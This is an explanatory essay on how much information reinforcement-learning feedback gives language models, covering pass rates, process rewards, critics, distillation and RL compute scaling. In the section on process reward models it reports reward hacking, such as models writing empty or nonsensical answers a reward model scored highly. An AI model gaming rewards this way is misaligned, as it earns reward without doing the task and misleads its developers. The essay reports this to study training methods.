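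A share p of the training examples included every running parity, and the rest gave only the answer. With 50 bits and p at 25%, a small language model was right only half the time under greedy decoding, even after about ten million examples. With p at 75%, the model soon solved the task perfectly without RL.

The model with few long examples had learned the method. When the researchers sampled its tokens according to their probabilities, it wrote out the running parities in a quarter of its attempts, the same share as in the training data, and got those right. In the other three-quarters it guessed and was right half the time, so its overall pass rate was 25% + ½ × 75%, or 62.5%.

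Greedy decoding hid this ability. A long answer starts with the first bit of the row, while a short answer starts with a guess. Once the model has written a token equal to the first bit, it can either continue or stop. The odds that it is in a long answer are p to (1 − p)/2, because only half of the short guesses match the first bit. At p = 25%, the model has a 40% chance of continuing and a 60% chance of stopping, so greedy decoding always stops. Greedy decoding continues only when p is above 1/3, which matches the threshold in the experiments.

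RL changes the mixture. All the long answers pass but only half of the short ones do. If the model trains on the attempts that pass, the share of long answers in the next round is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which doubles the odds of a long answer. From 25%, a single round gives 40%, enough to pass the threshold. From 1%, it takes six rounds, and from one in a million only 19. Each round removes half of the guesses, which is one bit's worth of selection between two ways of answering. In the experiments, GRPO and two other algorithms took the model from chance to 100% after a tiny number of attempts compared with pretraining, and its answers grew from one token to 50.

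Tsilivis and colleagues also proved the effect for a simpler model of linear predictors, with a reward that checks the working as well as the answer. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. The RL algorithm in the proof, STaR, trains the model on its own correct attempts with the next-token loss. The theorem therefore covers the kind of training that critics of the bit count often describe as inferior to RL.

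The result defeats the general claim that a signal with more bits always improves a task faster. Pretraining rewarded the model for reproducing the mixture in its data, short guesses included, and more examples from the same mixture would only have made the imitation more exact. (With 11 or 12 bits, the model did eventually learn to compute the parity directly.)

RL changed how the model usually answered. Sampling 101 answers from the pretrained model and taking the majority would have given nearly the same benefit without further training, because the majority would be right about 99% of the time. When RL began too early in pretraining, the answers grew longer but were sometimes still wrong.

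Multiplication showed the same dependence. When only a quarter of the training examples showed the working, a small model's accuracy on five-digit numbers rose from near 0% to 100% after the switch to RL. On seven-digit numbers, with the working shown in a tenth of the examples, pretraining did not teach the model the method in any of three runs, so RL had nothing to amplify.

A test closer to ordinary practice used a pretrained Llama model, fine-tuned on school word problems from GSM8K with the working included in only 5% of the examples. RL quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with the working in every example, and then higher. Its later solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, so the researchers suspect that it was drawing on its pretraining.

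### When the ability is missing

Patel replies to the claim that RL's bits are few but valuable by arguing that they are available only over a small part of the range of pass rates. A model that almost never succeeds gets almost none. He thinks this is also why RL mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. If the model has no ability to do a task, he says, it can't learn from the verdicts on that task.

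Reinforcement learning also yields fewer bits once the problems become too easy for the model. In Chaudhry's runs on problems of mixed difficulty, all eight attempts in a group got the same verdict in 26 to 29% of groups during the first 25 steps, and in 61 to 70% during the last 25. Those groups contributed nothing to training, so developers have to keep supplying harder problems as the model improves.

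Patel cites AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players, as an example of RL finding something new. AlphaGo trained by playing against itself, and an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50% even as the player improves. Most tasks for language models have no such opponent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after RL, giving them many attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better. As the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science problems, the original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 points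 ahead at 128 attempts.

In a separate run, the researchers tracked pass@1 and pass@256 during training. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. RL had raised the pass rate on problems the model could already sometimes solve, but reduced it to zero on a few others.

With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems, which had an average pass rate below 5%. The original model had produced a valid solution to 24 of the 25 it answered, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. Results on programming problems were similar, and a program rarely passes all its tests by luck.

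Results were similar on Chaudhry's puzzles, where the original model solved 98.0% of 100 problems within 64 attempts and the GRPO models solved 95.7 to 96.7%. But the original model's score left almost no room for improvement, so this test could hardly have detected a new ability.

These findings test the starting-point argument directly. If the original model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, RL needs to supply about eight bits of selection for the model to solve it every time. For many problems, RL did not supply even that much. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six RL algorithms, pass@1 after training was still more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256.

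Distillation, here supervised fine-tuning on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, produced a model that did better than the original at every number of attempts. Distillation gives feedback on every token, and those tokens come from a stronger model. From the information argument, we would expect this result for abilities the original model lacks.

But raising pass@1 is more useful than the word "eliciting" suggests. A user who gets 256 answers to a hard question still has to find the right one, unless a program can check them. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. A model that gets each of 30 necessary steps right half the time will complete all of them about once in a billion attempts, so its pass@k would be close to zero at any practical k. If RL on shorter problems raised the rate to 95% per step, the model would complete the whole task 21% of the time, which is a new ability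 by any practical measure, even though RL taught it no new kind of step.

The models in these experiments were small compared with those of leading companies, and the runs were short. Yue and colleagues suggest that much longer training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities, and they leave open whether a model given more RL would eventually overtake the original. Their evidence suggests that RL is efficient only for skills within the model's reach, but it doesn't show how far that reach extends.

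### Depth without breadth

Ord argues that RL can still take a model very far on the tasks it trains on, but that the thin signal limits improvement in the many other areas nobody chose. In contrast, pretraining on web text taught models about Ming dynasty politics and fashion as well as mathematics, so a better score on one subject usually went with improvement in others. Even the developers of GPT-3 and GPT-4 didn't know about some of the models' abilities until the public tried them. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL.

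He cites DeepMind's game-playing programs as precedents. The Atari agents became far better than people at some games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. A system that was superhuman at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses.

However, those agents started from random weights, while a language model starts RL with broad abilities from pretraining. RL then changes its weights very little. O'Neill said on the podcast that repeated supervised fine-tuning eventually makes a model forget general abilities, whereas RL preserves them better but, for the same reason, can add only a little new knowledge.

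Ord presents the idea as a best guess, and the evidence so far is mixed. On the same podcast, Millidge said that RL already produces some generalisation in practice. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that models reuse the same story themes and character names after RL. In Chaudhry's experiment, training with GRPO on easy problems alone raised accuracy on larger and longer ones from 25.0% to 33.8%, but these were puzzles of the same type.

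A few bits can change a model's behavior broadly. Selecting one strategy in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, whether the strategy helps only with competition geometry or is a habit that helps with almost everything, such as checking an answer before giving it. Facts are different, because learning one seldom teaches the model another. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should be widest on tasks that depend on knowledge and smallest on tasks that depend on how carefully the model uses what it knows.

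## Can an episode be made to teach more?

The one-bit limit comes from the pass-or-fail reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. A developer can get closer to the limit by choosing better tasks, or raise it with richer feedback from a source such as a test suite, a judge model or a stronger teacher. The model may also learn that source's mistakes.

### Tasks the model passes half the time

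Moving from tasks with a 1% pass rate to tasks near 50% gives about 12 times as much signal per attempt without any new feedback.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) trained models mainly on the questions with the highest variance of success, p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This method reached higher final accuracy across several models and datasets, and could do so in a third of the training steps. *SPEED-RL* (2025) supports this choice with a theorem that relates the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio to the pass rate.

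Nobody knows the pass rates in advance, and they change during training. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem with a true pass rate of 50%, the measured rate is typically off by about 18 points. Another network can predict the rate, but this can also go wrong. If the predictor can't distinguish problems the model always solves from an equal number it never solves, it predicts 50% for all of them. Yet all attempts at any one of these problems get the same reward, so they teach nothing. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) therefore trains its problem selector to predict how much rewards will vary across attempts at the same problem.

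Suitable tasks also run out. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) tracked the share of problems with pass rates between 1/8 and 7/8 over 200 training steps, and that share shrank as the model mastered more problems. On a tool-use dataset, most pass rates were close to 0 or 1 throughout, so few problems were suitable.

### Partial credit

A program that passes 7 of 10 tests could get a reward of 0.7 instead of 0. This score has 11 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Partial credit helps most when full success is rare, because a pass/fail reward then carries almost no information, but the number of tests passed may still vary a lot between attempts.

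A reward stored as a 32-bit number carries 32 bits of information only if about four billion different scores are equally likely and every digit is meaningful. Suppose a judge model grades essays from 0 to 100, with all grades equally common, and its grade for the same essay typically varies by 5 points between readings. Each grade then provides only about 2.3 bits of information about the essay's quality, however many decimal places it has.

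Standard training also uses the score only to scale the update for the whole attempt. Under the basic policy gradient, raising a reward from 0.71 to 0.72 moves the weights about 1% further in the same direction. The extra digit adds no information about which tokens earned the credit. GRPO can magnify meaningless differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two attempts, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1.

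Measured gains from partial credit are hard to find. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on maths with several kinds of reward and roughly equal compute. The best pass@1 on 500 test problems was 70.8% with a reward for the final answer alone and 70.2% with partial credit. With 500 problems, each score is uncertain by about 2 points, which is more than the difference between them.

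### A verdict on every step

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to judge each step of a solution, which could add signal to the verdict on the final answer. Suppose a 10,000-token attempt has 50 steps, each step is right 97% of the time independently of the others, and one wrong step spoils the answer. The pass rate is then 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, and the final verdict carries 0.76 bits. A right-or-wrong verdict on each step carries 0.19 bits, for a total of 9.7 bits per attempt.

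Suppose a stronger model reviews every token and objects to one in 100. Its objections carry about 0.08 bits per token, or 808 bits in total.

| Feedback on a 10,000-token attempt | Yes-or-no verdicts | Most bits possible | Bits in this example | Pretraining advantage at 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 40,000 times |
| Each step | 50 | 50 | 9.7 | 3,100 times |
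| Each token | 10,000 | 10,000 | 808 | 37 times |

Unlike the final verdict, the step verdicts show where the attempt went wrong. But some of the 808 bits would be about the reviewer's preferred wording, so that figure overstates what the model learns about solving the problem.

DeepSeek lists process reward models (PRMs) among its failed attempts in developing R1. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were often poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand. DeepSeek also concluded that a model-based PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to earn reward without doing the task.

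Other researchers have documented such hacking. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of calculating the baseline penalised attempts with more steps, so the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model learned to write empty or nonsensical answers, which its PRM scored highly. With a PRM trained without human step labels, hacking began later, but the model eventually began stopping after one step. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), rewarding each sentence that was faithful to the source led the model to write correct sentences that added nothing. The researchers then penalised sentences too similar to earlier ones.

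*Stop Summation* adds the verified final reward to the step rewards to keep training stable. In a run that doubled the weight of the step rewards, training collapsed at step 365.

### Learned critics

The second network in PPO, called a critic, predicts the final reward from a partial attempt. If its prediction falls from 60% to 20% over a few tokens, training can penalize those tokens in particular. A critic trained only on final rewards can't add information that those rewards lacked, but it can apply what it learned from earlier attempts to the current one. Training on the critic's predictions in place of the eventual outcome is called bootstrapping. It reduces noise, but the critic's errors then distort the update.

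Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a study from the company Scale AI, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. To explain the results, they measured how closely an update points in the ideal direction, which is the one that would raise the average reward fastest:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat{g}_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

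Here g is the ideal direction and ĝ_B is the estimate from a batch of B attempts. The cosine between them is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. The noise scale ν measures how noisy single attempts are, and c is the value the cosine approaches in very large batches.

Suppose PPO has c = 0.6 and ν = 200, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 100 attempts, PPO's cosine is 0.35 and GRPO's is 0.16. With 10,000 attempts, PPO's is 0.59 and GRPO's is 0.85. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 1,900 attempts because a larger batch averages out noise but can't remove the bias from PPO's critic.

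The experiments followed this pattern. With agents doing tasks in a computer terminal, PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO at batches of 128 and 512 attempts. PPO with 128 attempts per step matched GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the compute (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). At 2,048 attempts the two methods tied, but GRPO used 18 to 29% less compute because it had no critic to train.

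Longer episodes make a critic more valuable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 actions to 200, with one reward at the end in both cases. The evidence for language models is weaker. The terminal experiments had one training run per setting, and Wei and colleagues gave the critics help that an ordinary critic lacks, by pretraining them and showing them reference answers or grading tests hidden from the model.

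### Weighting tokens by what they settle

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *IAPO*, give more credit to tokens that make the final answer clearer. The score for a token is the drop in uncertainty about the answer when the model writes it:

$$s_t = H(\text{answer} \mid \text{text before } t) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{text up to and including } t)$$

The method estimates each entropy by interrupting the attempt, making the model answer immediately and reading the probabilities. If the entropy falls from 3 bits to 1 after a token, that token gets a score of 2 bits. Training adds this score to the usual GRPO advantage, along with a term that encourages exploration.

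After training, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model wrote 47% less reasoning on GSM8K without losing accuracy. With that many fewer tokens, a verdict on the outcome provides almost twice as many bits per token. Estimating the entropies from scratch at every token would take far too much compute, so the method stores the model's intermediate results and runs only a short continuation from each position.

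These scores measure how confident the model becomes, and it can become confident in a wrong answer. They contain no outside information. Only the outcome reward and the sign of the exploration term depend on whether the answer was right.

### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes the attempt, and a teacher model scores every token. The reward for token y_t is

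$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

with both probabilities conditioned on the same preceding text. If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gave it 4%, the score is −3.3 bits, so training makes the token less likely. The teacher only has to read the attempt, which is much faster than writing one.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* tested this denser signal. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model by RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in under ten steps. Distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, so in total it used 50 to 100 times less compute than RL.

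But that saving leaves out the RL that produced the teacher. To get the first trained model, a developer would have to run the 70 steps of RL and then the distillation. Distillation took far less compute than RL in the experiment because, according to Thinking Machines Lab, it can skip the search for good strategies, which takes up most of RL's compute.

When a good teacher model already exists, distillation can improve a model more than RL does, with less compute. Alibaba's Qwen team raised a small model's AIME score from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of RL. Starting from the same 55.0%, on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours, about one-fifteenth as much compute per point gained.

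The teacher doesn't have to be stronger in every way. After fine-tuning on a company's internal documents, a Qwen3 model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the model's earlier version raised the score to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge.

A dense signal still fails if the teacher is unsuitable. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't seen in training. In Gernitis's small experiment, token scores from a larger model raised accuracy much less than a reward for the final answer did. A company training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

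### Learning from error messages

Many environments return more than a verdict. If a program crashes, the error message may give the line number and the input that caused the crash. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this text to make the model its own teacher. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), puts the feedback f in the prompt and makes the same model re-score its original attempt. A token's advantage is

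$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, the model wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model was given this feedback, its probabilities shifted where the code set the end of the range, so training changed mainly that part. This also works when every attempt in a group fails, a case in which GRPO learns nothing.

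On 131 recent competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. The extra scoring pass added little time. A version of SDPO that averaged the token scores into one number per attempt did worse than the full method but still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped even without credit for individual tokens.

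SDPO depends on the model understanding the feedback. It gained little on small Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), SDPO scored 26.3% on code for graphics chips with execution feedback and 30.4% without it. It scored lower with feedback in all three pairs of runs, although scores varied by about 8 points between runs.

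A common variant gives the self-teacher a reference solution instead of an error message. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting scores could be used to locate mistakes. They marked the errors in wrong solutions to logic and maths problems, then measured how much the teacher's probabilities shifted just after the first error, compared with error-free passages of the same attempt. The difference was close to zero, between −0.17 and +0.21 standard deviations. Even averaged over whole attempts, the scores didn't reliably separate right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem, so thousands of scores per attempt gave less information about success than the one-bit verdict.

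Finding an error takes reasoning, which a model can't do if it only scores an existing text. When the teacher's prompt included a critique written beforehand by a model, the scores changed at the errors, by 0.63 to 1.20 standard deviations with critiques from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage near a true error in 57 to 67% of wrong attempts, and the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model did so in 18 to 21% of its own wrong attempts. Writing the critiques made each training step take 6% longer when the student wrote them and about a fifth longer with an outside critic. The training tests were small, with at most 320 puzzles and 100 steps.

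Another built-in problem with self-teachers is that they see a reference the student won't have when it solves a new problem. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) restarted a 1.7-billion-weight model partway through failed attempts, and the model reached the right answer in 77% of cases with the reference in view and 37% without it. The student can't reproduce choices that depend on text it can't see, so it learns an average over what the text might have contained, which can make it less certain.

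*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, identifies the main failure as collapse, in which the model's range of reasoning paths steadily narrows. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which saved compute and did no harm in those tests. But for models that reason at length, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds that this kind of feedback can weaken the searching that makes long reasoning useful.

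### Dividing a fixed budget

Richer feedback takes compute that could have paid for more attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide the attempts themselves, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. The total is

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

where B_p is the number of problems per step, n the number of attempts at each problem and M the number of steps. The best n rose with the budget and then levelled off. With 32 problems per step, going from 512 attempts per problem to 2,048 brought no further gain.

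On problems that the original model solved 30 to 60% of the time, more attempts made its success more reliable. On problems it solved at most once in 16 attempts, the model needed more attempts to find any success. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 8 attempts has an 8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 99% chance.

In a July 2026 study, Wilhelm and Kao divided compute into generating attempts, updating the weights and running the reward model. With simple rule-based rewards, the runs that scored highest on their own training reward spent about 72% of the budget on updates. With a process reward model (PRM), the best share was about 44%, partly because the PRM itself used some of the budget.

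The best run with a dedicated 7-billion-weight PRM reached a pass@1 of 71.4%, compared with 70.8% for the final-answer reward. The difference is three problems in 500, so the study gives no good evidence that step-by-step feedback was worth its compute. It tested one family of models on maths only, with few repeated runs and just two attempts per group.

### Which remedies stay tied to real success?

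Choosing tasks by pass rate leaves every verdict genuine, although it changes which tasks the model practises. A critic is also safe if training uses it only as a baseline. For any number b that doesn't depend on the token chosen,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible tokens always add up to 1. Subtracting b therefore leaves the average update unchanged, so a bad critic makes training noisier without changing its aim. With bootstrapping, this guarantee no longer holds. In Wei and colleagues' control tasks, PPO scored within 0.004 of the lightly bootstrapped version when it used the critic only as a baseline, so avoiding that bias cost almost nothing.

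Partial credit is useful only to the extent that the partial score tracks real success. A program that always prints "no" may pass half the tests for a yes-or-no problem. Step rewards and teachers go further and replace real success as the goal. A student that matches its teacher perfectly earns the maximum score even on problems the teacher gets wrong, because the method never checks the answer. SDPO's feedback comes from the environment, but the model's own interpretation of that feedback determines which tokens to change, and Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the updates. Adding GRPO's outcome signal helped their smallest model, whose interpretations were least reliable, but slightly hurt the larger ones.

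Maniparambil and colleagues describe another design, in which the verdict determines whether training makes an attempt more or less likely, and the self-teacher determines only how strongly to adjust each token. A mistaken teacher can then credit the wrong tokens but can't reward a failed attempt. If every attempt in the group fails, though, the group-relative verdict gives no direction for the teacher to scale, so the teacher adds no signal on the problems where it would be most useful.

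## How much reinforcement learning compute matches a given increase in pretraining compute?

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates that RL compute has to grow about a million-fold to give the same gain as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the increase from each GPT model to the next up to GPT-4. Because AI companies usually keep their training curves confidential, Ord made the estimate in two steps. He compared RL with inference scaling using OpenAI's charts, then inference scaling with pretraining using older studies.

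### Two slopes on one chart

Ord started from two charts that OpenAI used to introduce o1, which plot pass@1 on the AIME against the logarithm of RL compute and of inference compute (what the finished model uses on each answer). OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord's November 2025 revision of the essay reproduces a later version of the charts with relative numbers, which confirm that each compute axis spans a factor of 100.

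The points in both charts lie close to straight lines. By Ord's reading, 100 times more inference compute raised the pass rate from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope.

If the two kinds of compute contribute independently, the pass rate is

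$$P = P_0 + a \log_{10} I + b \log_{10} R$$

where I is the inference compute, R the RL compute, and a and b the two slopes. Multiplying I by some factor x gives the same gain as multiplying R by x^(a/b). With a/b equal to 2, RL compute has to grow by the square of the inference factor. To match 100 times more inference, a developer needs 10,000 times more RL, and to match about 3 times more inference, 10 times more RL.

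Small reading errors matter because the ratio of the slopes is an exponent. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, the climb from 20% to 80% takes 4,300 times as much RL compute, which Ord rounds up to 10,000. If the two ends of the RL line were each off by 3 points, about one AIME problem, in opposite directions, the gain would be 27 or 39 points instead of 33, and the climb would take 28,000 or 1,200 times as much compute, respectively.

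The RL chart also leaves out how many tokens the model used per answer at each stage of training. This matters because longer reasoning can account for most of a model's gain. In an earlier analysis, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model he assumes it was built on. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the reasoning model scored 6 points higher at the same number of tokens, and another 28 points higher when it used up to 30 times as many. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for 82% of the gain. The share was 63% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 92% on a mock AIME.

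If o1's answers also grew longer during training, some of the 33 points came from extra inference compute. The slope at a fixed answer length would then be lower, and RL compute would need to grow by more than 10,000 times. One can also argue that RL taught the model to reason for longer, so the whole gain should count. The chart alone doesn't show whether the slope includes gains from longer answers.

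### The o3 curve and the models after it

Ord checked his reading against a chart from the launch of o3 in April 2025. The chart uses another version of the AIME and covers three orders of magnitude of compute for o1's training and one more for o3's. Across the whole range, the pass rate rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. This is close to the 16.5 points in the o1 chart, and the trend continued from o1 to o3.

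OpenAI's presenters didn't explain the compute axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it most likely shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be implausible if that were all its training compute. The article also notes that accuracy in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. This supports the shape of the curve but not its slope, because the compute per step depends on the length of the attempts.

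The charts also let Ord compare o1 and o3 at equal numbers of tokens. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, so by the rule above o1 should need about 3 times as many tokens to match it, and it did. This is the best of his checks because it doesn't depend on how long the answers were. But o3 may also have had better training problems and methods than o1, and Ord pointed out in his earlier analysis that comparing released models means attributing the gains from such improvements to RL compute. Tenfold more RL compute on its own may therefore improve performance less than 3 times more inference does.

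Differences in pretraining don't distort the comparison if SemiAnalysis is right that these models share one pretrained model.

Similarly, o3 needed about 3 times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of bugs to fix in real software. Ord writes that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but he has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the result agrees with the rule only if we assume that increase.

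This leaves two RL curves, both from OpenAI and both on AIME problems. Ord argues that other companies can't be scaling RL notably better, because their base and reasoning models are about as good as OpenAI's. That doesn't follow, since a company with a steeper curve could have reached the same performance with less compute.

The evidence on inference scaling is broader. Ord found about the same slope for Sonnet 3.7 on the mock AIME and for many of OpenAI's reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He notes that scores for some models and benchmarks level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a lower one. RL compares better when the inference slope is lower.

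The slope also depends on how a developer uses the extra inference compute. OpenAI reports that o1 solved 74% of problems on the 2024 AIME with one answer, 83% with the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. These gains are only 5 or 6 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 30 for longer reasoning, partly because there is less room for improvement above 74%. Still, an exchange rate based on sampling more answers would make RL look about three times as good as inference, instead of half as good.

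### From inference to pretraining

Ord compares pretraining with inference using a 2021 paper by Andy Jones and a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. He writes that, in both, 100 times more pretraining compute gives roughly the same improvement as 1,000 times more inference. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, matching that hundredfold increase in pretraining would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

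Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of the board. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and played them against each other to rate them. He also varied the size of the search each agent ran before a move, from 1 node to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent perform equally well with about 15 times less compute during play.

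By that measure, 100 times more training compute matches 15 × 15, or 225, times more inference compute, not 1,000 times more. Jones's experiment couldn't have shown a 1,000-fold difference in inference compute within one network, because the largest search was only 512 times the smallest.

Jones's training compute is RL compute, not next-token pretraining compute, because AlphaZero starts from random weights and learns by playing against itself, although search gives the network a target for every move. Jones found that tenfold more RL was worth more than tenfold more inference, whereas Ord found the opposite for o1.

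Villalobos and Atkinson studied several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, such as generating many answers and choosing the best, in language models and other systems. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their conclusion that the techniques vary too much for precise numbers. Their rule of thumb is that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of compute. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a post from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, each order of magnitude of training compute saved requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference.

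A hundredfold saving in training compute would then require 100 to 10,000 times more inference compute. Ord's figure of 1,000 is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. A saving that large would also normally take more than one technique, and Villalobos and Atkinson expected that two techniques together would usually save less than the sum of their separate savings.

In another report that same month, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) writes that ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining, and that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. At that rate, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining again takes 100 to about 10,000 times more inference.

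The MIRI post also compares language models directly. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (The post describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but its token counts give 1.2.) The comparison covers one score on one benchmark, and the models may differ in more than training compute. Still, the ratio is close to Jones's 15. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in pretraining would be worth about 200 times more inference.

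The measured conversions therefore support an inference factor of around 200 better than one of 1,000. If RL compute has to grow by the square of that factor, the exchange rate is 40,000 to 50,000 instead of a million.

The straight lines can't extend that far. At 30 points per tenfold increase, 1,000 times more inference would add 90 points to an AIME score. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a million times more RL would add 99 points. A model that already solves more than a tenth of the problems can't gain that much. So the estimate assumes that the ratio between the slopes stays the same on harder tasks, where nobody has measured it.

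### Can a better recipe make the slope steeper?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replies to Ord. It accepts that when more inference is enough for a model to solve a task, scaling inference often takes less compute than scaling RL. But it questions the size of the gap and recommends taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt", because the o1 chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axes, and outsiders don't know the details that scaling trends depend on. Ord's revised essay answers the objection about the missing numbers, at least for relative compute.

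Epoch AI mainly objects that better algorithms can change the slope. When OpenAI developed o1 and o3, RL was a small part of the training cost, so the company had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI expects that better methods and more varied training tasks have probably made the curves steeper since then.

Its evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They found that the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute:

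$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R_C is the pass rate after compute C and R_0 is the starting pass rate. A is the upper limit that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Curves fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

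The researchers combined existing techniques into a recipe they call ScaleRL. For example, chips generate attempts continuously instead of waiting for each training step, and the recipe computes the model's final layer at higher precision so that the probabilities match between the chips that generate attempts and those that train on them. According to Epoch AI, ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of the GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's, even with the pass rate on a linear axis and compute on a logarithmic one, as in Ord's charts.

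If a better recipe doubled the slope of OpenAI's RL curve, tenfold more RL would match tenfold more inference, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100. Several details of the study make that hard to conclude.

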